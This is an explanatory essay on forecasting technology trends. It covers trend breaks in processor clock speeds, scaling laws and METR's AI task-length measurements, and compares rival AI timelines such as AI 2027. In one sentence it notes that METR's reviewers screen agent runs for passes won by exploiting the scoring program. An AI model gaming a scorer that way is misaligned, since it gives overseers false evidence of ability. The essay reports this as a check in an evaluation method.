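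In the hindcasts, errors grew with time roughly as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that each year's shock tends to have the same sign as the previous year's, so shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. They set their model's parameter for this to 0.63 because that value made the predicted errors match the observed ones. With that setting, the standard error of the three-year forecast rises from 2.1K to 2.6K.

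| Years ahead (seven past changes) | Standard error, simple form | With autocorrelation | Factor of error with autocorrelation if K = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1K | 1.1K | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.1K | 2.6K | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.9K | 3.8K | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.9K | 6.5K | 13 |

A scatter (K) of 0.4 is realistic for a fast-moving technology. K was 0.24 for transistors, 0.38 for memory chips and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, and it tended to be larger for technologies that improved faster. If performance doubles every year, the forecast for three years ahead is an eightfold gain, and one standard error either way gives a range from 2.8-fold to 23-fold. The trend line reaches those values at one and a half and four and a half years, so the forecast is uncertain by about a year and a half in each direction. A forecaster with only seven changes from which to estimate K should allow for about 22% more error on top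 of this.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of their technologies had trend breaks, but find them "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". This is the best evidence for relying on trends, because the hindcasts include the effects of whatever obstacles those industries met.

However, the sample is biased in favour of trend forecasts. The researchers dropped 13 technologies that failed a test for improvement over their whole history, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The test could also have excluded a technology that improved for years and then got worse, even though a forecaster partway through that history couldn't have known it would do so. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, though they had much less data for forecasts that long.

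### Why processor clocks stopped getting faster

A processor's clock speed, the number of cycles it performs each second, rose exponentially for decades and then almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), the square of the voltage and the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that engineers could shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion, making the chip faster without making it hotter. Here is the arithmetic for one generation of chips, in which every length shrinks to 0.7 of its former size.

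| Change per generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.43 | × 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2.04 | × 2.04 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2.04 |

Dennard scaling failed because the supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which designers have to lower along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns fully off. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 0.1 volts multiplies the leakage current by roughly ten or more. Leakage was too small to matter when thresholds were high, but once it wasted substantial power, designers had to hold the supply voltage nearly constant. Continuing to raise the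 clock speed would then have doubled the heat per unit of area with every generation.

Engineers could foresee this problem, at least by the end. In October 2003, ACM Queue printed a warning that power would become "prohibitively large" if chip makers kept doubling the logic on a chip and raising its speed by 40% per generation, even if the voltage fell by 15% each time. Using the capacitances in the table, power would rise by about 42% per generation. A Pentium 4 already used about 75 watts, so a chip four generations later would have needed about 300 watts.

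The industry's official forecasts were much more optimistic. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) shows the 2001 roadmap projecting clock speeds of 1.7 gigahertz in 2001, 5.2 in 2005, 6.7 in 2007, 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016. The previous roadmap had projected 4.15 gigahertz for 2005, according to Design & Reuse, but even that was too high, since the fastest Pentium 4 reached only 3.8. Ray Kurzweil also used roadmap figures outside the industry. The source note for his chart, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, lists them as its data for 2001 to 2016, although his book came out in 2005.

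The roadmaps warned mostly about obstacles to shrinking transistors, not to raising clock speeds. An online review, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, quotes warnings from 1999 and 2001 that a "Red Brick Wall" might stop transistors from shrinking further within a few years. Transistors kept shrinking, but the clock speeds forecast in the same documents turned out to be far too high.

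Intel's clock speeds rose from 5 megahertz with the 8086 in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, or 29% a year. Ten more years at that rate would have given about 49 gigahertz. Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling* compares the 2004 Pentium with a later Intel chip that ran at up to 4.4 gigahertz. For a technology improving this fast, Farmer and Lafond's data suggest a yearly scatter of about 0.19. If scatter were the only source of error, the chance of a shortfall this large would be about 1 in 3,000 in their simple model, or about 1 in 180 with autocorrelation. It is much more plausible that the process behind the trend had changed than that the industry was very unlucky.

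Other measures kept improving. The Pentium had about 125 million transistors and a power rating of 115 watts, while the later chip had 1.4 billion and a rating of 88. Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) identified power as the constraint that forced this change. The extra processors helped programs that can divide their work much more than programs that must do everything in sequence. Neural networks divide easily, so AI lost little. Extending the trend in transistor counts would therefore have worked well, even though the same method was wrong by a factor of eleven for clock speed.

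### Breaks in scaling laws

Some AI trends are also smooth, such as Kaplan's scaling law for pretraining. The points lie so close to the line that K, which measures scatter, is tiny, and a forecaster who relies on K alone will be very confident in the forecast.

In 2022 Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed the broken neural scaling law, a formula that joins several straight segments on a logarithmic graph with smooth bends. It fitted results from vision, language and other tasks, including curves that a single straight line could not describe. Each segment can be flatter or steeper than the one before it. If Kaplan's exponent halved at some point, ten times the computation would reduce the error by 5.6% instead of 11%, and an 11% reduction would take a hundred times the computation.

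This formula describes a bend well once some of the data lie near it. It is much less useful when all the data come from well before a sharp bend, because those points are consistent with almost anything afterwards. The 2024 slowdown in pretraining may have been such a bend. Sarma and colleagues write more generally that trend extrapolation "cannot predict discontinuities", whether breakthroughs or plateaus.

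Predicting too early that a trend will break is also a common mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticizes the habit of answering every exponential with the remark that it must eventually flatten into an S-shaped curve, which is true but doesn't help predict when. Its examples include United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off, and energy forecasters who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would stall.

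Solar power is also a warning against relying on simple extrapolation. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond noted that extrapolating the trend would put solar at 20% of all energy consumption by 2027, whereas an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency put it at 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. The agency's figure now looks far too low, but the extrapolated one is almost certainly too high.

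### Estimating the chance of a break

A forecaster who knows only how long a trend has lasted can use Laplace's rule of succession. The rule first treats every yearly chance of a break, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, and each unbroken year makes the high values less likely. After n unbroken years, the chance that the next year will also be unbroken is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After seven years, that is 8/9. If the eighth year is unbroken, the chance for the ninth is 9/10, and if the ninth is too, the chance for the tenth is 10/11. Multiplying the three gives an 8/11, or 73%, chance that the trend will last three more years, so the chance of a break within that time is 27%.

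Astral Codex Ten uses a similar rule, Lindy's law, under which a process that nobody understands typically lasts about as long again as it has so far. The essay treats the current era of AI progress as seven years old, which gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. Laplace's rule gives 20% for the same period.

Treating the growth in processor clock speeds from 1978 to 2004 as 26 unbroken years gives a 27% chance of a break within the following ten years. This estimate is much more sensible than 1 in 3,000 and requires no knowledge of leakage currents.

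The rule depends heavily on what counts as a break. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete seems to have started growing faster around 2024. If that was only scatter, the seven years contain no break, and the rule gives a 27% chance of one within three years. If it was a break, the rule gives a 49% chance of another in that time. The rule also ignores what people know about causes. An engineer who had read the 2003 warning about power should have put the chance of a break in clock speeds well above the rule's estimate.

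### When the model itself may be wrong

A forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that a trend will break and the chance that the event will still happen on time if it does. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to combine the two in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about tiny risks of catastrophe, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but arguments of that type are wrong one time in a thousand, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

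The same reasoning applies to a trend forecast. The chance of the event is the chance that the model holds times the chance of the event if it does, plus the chance that the model fails times the chance of the event in that case. Suppose an extrapolation gives 95%, there is a 25% chance that the trend fails, and the event would then have a 30% chance. The result is

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.7875

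The forecaster should therefore say 79% instead of 95%. The chance of being wrong is about four times as large as the model's error bars imply.

The obvious objection is that someone chose the 25% and the 30%. Other reasonable choices give quite different answers.

| Chance that the trend fails | Event then has a 10% chance | 30% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% | 92% |
| 25% | 74% | 79% | 86% |
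| 40% | 61% | 69% | 81% |

The calculation can't justify a figure as exact as 79%, but every entry in the table is below 95%. Reporting 95% without the adjustment assumes either that the trend cannot fail or that its failure would make no difference. Forecasters can use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of failure rather than relying on how optimistic they feel.

The forecaster can also estimate the chance of the event after a break by specifying the kind of break. If a break at the start halves the growth rate of the trend that doubles every year, the expected gain after three years is 2.8-fold instead of eightfold. With a yearly scatter of 0.4, the three-year error is so wide that the model can predict a gain of only 1.5-fold or more with 95% confidence. Progress at half speed would still reach that gain about 74% of the time, so the combined chance, allowing for both a break and no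 break, is about 90%. With a scatter of 0.1, the model would predict at least a 5.2-fold gain with the same confidence, but the chance of reaching it after the break is about 1%, and the combined chance falls to about 71%. The adjustment therefore matters most for the smoothest trends, where forecasters are least inclined to make it.

### Counting obstacles twice

Each of these corrections is reasonable, but a forecaster who applies all of them may overcorrect. The forecast errors Farmer and Lafond measured come from real histories that include trend breaks. They tuned the autocorrelation to 0.63 to match those errors, and a break produces a run of bad years that can look much like autocorrelation, so that value may partly reflect breaks. A forecaster who uses the wider error of 2.6K and then subtracts the full allowance for a 25% chance of failure has probably counted some of the same obstacles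 twice.

It is safer to check which data the estimate of scatter comes from. If it comes from a single AI trend over a few unbroken years, it doesn't include any breaks in the trend, and the forecaster should add a separate allowance for them. If the error bars come from hindcasts on many technologies, they already include the usual breaks. Any further allowance should be for something those technologies did not face, such as growth in spending that cannot continue for another three years. In either case, it is a mistake to move the forecast date back for everyday bugs and delays, because the trend's average rate of change (its drift) already includes their effect.

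### Breaks upward

Progress can also be faster than a trend predicts, and extrapolation is especially unreliable for tasks that AI systems cannot yet do. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolating from past performance works well once systems have some minimal competence at a task. Before that, there is little performance to extrapolate from, so a forecaster who relies on the method will dramatically underestimate progress.

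A benchmark score can seem to jump even when the underlying skill improves gradually. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 59%. Someone who extended the trend in the early scores would have missed the jump, much as forecasters missed the rise on the MATH benchmark.

The effort behind the trend could also grow faster than before. Bloom and colleagues found that research needs ever more people, which is normally a reason to expect a slowdown. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that if AI systems become as capable as human researchers, a company can add researchers by adding computing power, and this might outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, so their projected delay applies only if they are right.

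Allowing for upward breaks in the trend raises a forecast that already accounts for model uncertainty. Suppose one in three failures of the trend is an acceleration that makes the event practically certain, and the other two leave it with a 30% chance. The chance of the event after a failure is then 53%, and the combined forecast is 85% instead of 79%. Someone preparing for the event would also need to include an earlier date in the plan, since in this example the trend has about an 8% chance of speeding up before the forecast comes due.

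## Rival forecasts of the AI task-length trend

METR's time horizon is probably the most cited trend in AI forecasting. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Forecasters who start from these measurements have variously projected a plateau that should already have begun, a seven-year delay for one milestone, and a burst of self-improvement in 2027. They disagree mainly about what keeps the trend going and how much of real work it measures.

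### How METR measures task length

METR's suite of 228 tasks comes mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people try the tasks first, typically about four per task according to Nguyen and Fithian, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid times, so it uses an estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs where the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program.

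METR fits a curve to each model's results to estimate how fast its odds of success fall as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which the odds are even. This length is the model's 50% horizon. For example, if a model's odds halve whenever task length doubles, and are 4 to 1 on 15-minute tasks (an 80% success rate), they are 2 to 1 on half-hour tasks, 1 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 1 to 4 on four-hour tasks. This model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

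A long task has to be one coherent piece of work, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times. The people timed on the tasks start without background knowledge, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

### The series and its doubling times

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
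| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's table of January 2026, when it introduced its current task suite. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The change of suite had a larger effect, lengthening GPT-5's horizon by 56% from the 2 hours 17 minutes measured on the old tasks. At a four-month doubling time, that increase is equivalent to two and a half months of progress.

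METR's original paper on the trend, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Later estimates are about four months, which is also the figure Newsroom America uses when describing the plot. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of 3.3 with a seven-month doubling time, 8 with a four-month one, and 17 with an 89-day one.

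Forecasters who think the growth rate changed in 2024 have only about two years of data on the new rate. Those who assume a constant rate can use all seven years, but they have to explain why recent models lie so far above the trend line. The time horizon grew twelvefold in less than a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have produced roughly a threefold increase.

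### Beyond 16 hours

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and there are few of them. Suppose ten tasks take about 16 hours each and a model solves five. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 19% to 81%. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, as in the example above, the model's horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 70 hours. Results on shorter tasks narrow this range only if the curve has the right shape for the longest tasks, where METR has the least data to check it.

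Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its title describes the capabilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". The evidence is mixed on tasks that need judgment. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In designing AI evaluations, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", but METR's staff still found none of the designs useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

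### What the doubling time is worth

A working month is about 167 hours (40 hours a week for 50 weeks, divided by 12). A 16-hour horizon must double 3.4 times to reach that length. Naam put the same model's 80% horizon at four hours, which must double 5.4 times. The dates below are calculated from May 2026.

| Path | One-month tasks at 50% | One-month tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 14 months, June 2027 | 22 months, February 2028 |
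| Doubling every 7 months | 24 months, April 2028 | 38 months, June 2029 |
| Two-year stall, then every 4 months | 38 months, June 2029 | 46 months, February 2030 |

The slower rate adds three months per doubling, so over eight doublings it delays the forecast date as much as a two-year stall. For nearer milestones, the stall adds more delay. A forecaster who has settled on a doubling time may therefore still be two years too early because of one obstacle, and an obstacle that researchers have not yet reached does not show up in the past data.

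### The S-curve of February 2026

An S-curve, or sigmoid, grows almost exponentially at first, then in a nearly straight line, and finally levels off. Its inflection point, where growth is fastest, is halfway to the ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted such a curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and placed the inflection at 6 June 2025. They aimed to show that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, not that a plateau was certain.

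OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half in April 2025, and GPT-5 had one of 2 hours 17 minutes in August. A simple S-curve through these points reaches about 1 hour 50 minutes at the inflection date in early June, so it levels off at twice that, just under four hours. METR had already published a figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, two months before the paper's date, and Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. Even if the ceiling is raised by 56%, the amount the new suite added to GPT-5's score, it is still under six hours, so the simple S-curve was contradicted almost as soon as the paper appeared.

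The S-curve had fitted the older data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But the researchers measured errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons most of the influence. A 16-minute error on a 160-minute horizon counts 16 times as much as a four-minute error on a four-minute horizon, although the first is an error of 10% and the second of 100%. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so equal proportional errors count equally. The researchers themselves warn that the two scores are not strictly comparable, and the S-curve also has an extra parameter.

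Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It divides the horizon into a base ability, which comes mostly from pretraining, and a reasoning ability, which arrived with o1 in 2024. Each follows its own S-curve, and the model multiplies the two. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one passes its inflection, and then levels off. A long run of exponential growth could therefore come from several technologies that each rose and flattened in turn. If so, anyone who extends the trend assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving.

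In this version, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Reasoning would then be at half its final strength, so if base ability has nearly stopped growing, the horizon can at most double after that date. The results so far lean against this prediction. METR's November update found continued exponential progress on checkable tasks, and Anthropic's internal models finished between July and October 2026 continued a fast rise on a related index. But that index does not measure time horizons, and five months is a short time to see growth fade.

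METR rejects S-curve fits for another reason. An S-curve looks like an exponential until growth slows, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The two inflection dates illustrate the problem, since they are a year apart despite being fitted to data from the same AI models. For the same reason, METR's data could not have revealed a plateau much before it began.

### Slower growth in computing power

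Whitfill and colleagues anticipate an obstacle, slower growth in the computing power that companies can afford. In their compute-slowdown model, AI becomes able to complete one-month tasks later than simple extrapolation predicts, by four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%.

The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because more of its doublings fall after the slowdown. If horizons double every seven months until spending slows and every 21 months afterward, each doubling left at that point takes 14 months longer. If the 50% horizon has three doublings left, it arrives three and a half years late. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, it has 5.3 doublings left and arrives about six years late.

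Their result depends heavily on how long task horizons get before the projected slowdown in spending in about 2028. They assumed that horizons double every seven months. At that rate, starting from GPT-5's original horizon, models would reach 16 hours in about spring 2027. Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours roughly a year earlier. If horizons kept doubling every four months from May 2026, models would complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2027, before the slowdown, and most of the four-year delay would disappear. The slowdown could still delay later milestones.

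Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers' labour out of their main model but add it in an appendix. The result stays the same if labour and computing power grow at similar rates. However, AI systems that do research could make labour grow much faster, and the best evidence on this comes from inside Anthropic.

### Anthropic's faster year

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their conclusions on 5 November 2026. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

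METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research but considered that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People still ran the work, mostly with AI as an assistant. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave those answers little weight because a productivity gain for one person does not produce an equal gain for the whole company. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

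If METR's attribution is right, it counts against the compute-slowdown model, because progress accelerated when growth in training computation did not. It doesn't refute the model, because the model also includes the computation used in experiments. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also notes that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors.

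METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this judgment because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the judgment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that METR's report "is missing too much". METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

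thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If time horizons were doubling every four months before and the whole field sped up by 1.9 times, AI would reach one-month tasks in seven months instead of 14. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times would give five to ten months. These figures assume that one company's index translates directly into time horizons across the field, which nobody has shown.

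### Translating other benchmarks into hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to estimate horizons that METR can't measure directly. Its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, assigns each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if a third model was tested on both of their benchmarks. The scale can therefore continue after individual benchmarks saturate, and the paper used it to project future capabilities.

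The index has no natural unit, so a forecaster has to convert it into doublings of the task horizon. In the sample that Naam describes, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI puts recent growth at about 14 points a year, or 2.8 doublings a year, which is one every 4.3 months. This agrees well with the four-month readings, but the support is only partly independent because the conversion comes from models that METR had already measured.

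Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applied a conversion of this kind to Anthropic's index and estimated that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. No model had a reliable horizon of that length when the conversion was made, so the estimate assumes that a five-point gain corresponds to the same growth in task length at 30 hours as it did at one hour.

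Nguyen and Fithian explain why this may not hold. Apart from a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, but they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. If each doubling of length beyond 16 hours adds twice as much difficulty as earlier doublings did, models that improve at a constant rate will take eight months per doubling instead of four, and will reach one-month tasks after 27 months instead of 14. Observers would see a break in the trend and look for an obstacle in the research, even though the models had not slowed down. If difficulty instead stayed flat over some range of lengths, progress would seem to accelerate, which would be equally misleading.

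Their critique does not dispute the exponential growth. They never used release dates to estimate a model's horizon, so the growth is not an artifact of their statistics or METR's. When they rescaled their ability estimates and plotted them, the plot was almost identical to METR's. The trend seems to measure real improvement in software ability, but the hours on its axis are less certain than they look.

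### AI 2027 and its allowance for gaps

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. In one of its two forecasting methods, it first estimates when AI will match top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. It then adds time for each gap between that benchmark and the real job, such as longer tasks, larger bodies of code, work without ready-made feedback, several projects at once, and cost. It also adds time for difficulties not on the list, which makes it one of very few AI forecasts to allow explicitly for unanticipated technical difficulties.

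It is unclear whether the allowance was large enough, because the length of each gap was a judgment made without any record of how long similar gaps had taken. Adding the gaps together can overstate the delay. If two gaps take six months each and researchers work on both at once, they close in six months, not 12. But a common cause, such as a lack of good training signals for messy work, could lengthen several gaps at once.

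In a long critique published in 2025, the blogger titotal objected more to the growth curve than to the gaps. AI 2027 gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. The horizon then becomes infinite within four years even if it starts a thousand times shorter, so the measurements hardly affect the date. In METR's own comparison, an exponential fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date.

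Early results favoured the critics. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. One commenter pointed out that the AI 2027 curve required four hours by the end of the year and couldn't see how any company would reach that, and none did. Another noted that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best model had 75%. The best score had been about 64% when the scenario appeared, so the models had made about half of the expected gain. Faulty tests in the benchmark probably caused some of the shortfall.

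Claude Mythos Preview reached the four-hour mark in early 2026, about 12 months after the scenario's publication instead of the forecast nine, so progress ran at about three quarters of the forecast pace. The comparison is rough because METR changed its task suite in between.

The AI Futures Project also graded the scenario itself. It first put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what the scenario described, and later put it at about 75%. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take 35 months and happen in about March 2028. At 75%, it would happen around the end of October 2027. An error of 7 to 12 months would be small compared with Simon's error of thirty years, but the predicted dates for the scenario's boldest claims have not yet arrived.

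A constant percentage also hides how the comparison depends on the measure. Naam notes that the original forecast had models completing tasks several months long by now on a METR-style scale, far beyond even Todd's estimate. Yet thezvi calculates that the research speedup METR estimated at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Models seem to be behind schedule in the length of task they can do alone but, if METR's uncertain estimate is right, ahead in how much they help researchers.

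After METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the direction of this change but gives less than even odds that a system able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He suggests that many people who changed their dates overreacted to a few new points on a graph after paying too little attention to earlier evidence.

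### OpenAI's real research tasks

Data on what models do inside AI companies pose the strongest challenge to all these projections. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly success rates from January to July for research tasks of different lengths. In November, it released a longer series with a revised method. Google published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam used these figures to estimate 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes at OpenAI.

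Naam uses a higher figure for OpenAI than the one OpenAI reports because some failures may have causes other than the model, such as an ambiguous or impossible task or a broken tool. This adjustment makes the models look more capable, so it can't explain why the horizons are so short.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported on 18 November that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier and more verifiable. People reportedly disagree about how to interpret the gap. METR had expected such a gap. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests. METR also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

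The 33-fold gap between the benchmark trend and Naam's figure for OpenAI equals about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Real work will trail the benchmark by about that long if the ratio stays the same, and by longer if it grows. Naam argues that it is growing, though that depends on whether researchers were giving better models harder work.

The forecast depends heavily on the starting point. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. From October 2026, that would take 37 months at the four-month rate and 65 months at the seven-month rate, so one-month research tasks at 80% reliability would arrive in late 2029 or early 2032. The table above gives 2028 or 2029 for METR-style tasks at the same rates. Even these later dates assume that horizons on real tasks will double as fast as those on the benchmark, which they apparently did not do between June and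 October.

Anthropic has not published comparable figures. METR's finding that AI roughly doubled the company's pace doesn't contradict Naam's short horizons, because a model that can't run a project can still save a researcher a lot of time by doing hundreds of ten-minute tasks. The two measurements do lead to different forecasts. If doing many short tasks is enough to speed up research, long horizons could arrive sooner than the real-task trend suggests.

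### How to tell that an obstacle has arrived

When forecasters argue about which obstacles are most likely to break the trend, they usually name limits on computing power, tasks without clear scoring, and learning on the job. They can prepare for each by deciding in advance what result would show that researchers had run into it.

If computing power were the obstacle, growth in a company's total research computation would slow, and growth in its models' horizons would slow proportionally some months later. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth in computation would lengthen the doubling time from four months to eight, so horizons would grow 2.8-fold in a year instead of eightfold. One disappointing model would prove little, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 covered more than a tenfold range. Comparing companies would give stronger evidence. Computing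 power would be the likely cause if one company's spending slowed and only its models fell behind, whereas a slowdown in every company's models while spending kept rising would have another cause. If horizons kept doubling every four months for a year or two after spending slowed, that would show that researchers had found a way around the obstacle.

To detect an obstacle in work without clear scoring, researchers need a fixed set of judgment tasks, graded by experts who don't know whether a person or a model did the work. If several generations of models improved on checkable tasks but stayed level on these, researchers would have found the obstacle. The graders should use a scale rather than pass or fail. METR counted zero useful evaluation designs, but its quality ratings rose over the year, so the count alone would have wrongly suggested that the models weren't improving.

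Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so a high score on that index is not yet enough for this kind of work. These results come from a single round, and only testing later models on the same tasks could show whether progress has stopped or is just behind schedule.

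Learning on the job is the least visible of the three in METR's data. Dwarkesh Patel has argued that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context and learn from their mistakes over months, whereas a language model's training ends before it is deployed. METR chose self-contained tasks that don't require such context, so its measured time horizons could keep doubling even if models got no better at learning on the job.

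A direct test would give a model and a new employee the same 50 related tasks from one project, in order, and let both keep notes. A person might need ten hours for the first task and two for the last. If, over several generations of models, the model's success rate was no higher at the end than at the start, researchers would have met this obstacle. If the model improved about as much as the person did, researchers would have overcome the obstacle or worked around it. Notes and other memory software may be enough. OpenAI's memory features helped GPT-6 Astra greatly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But a game lasts a few hours at most, and nobody has yet published a comparable test covering a month's work.
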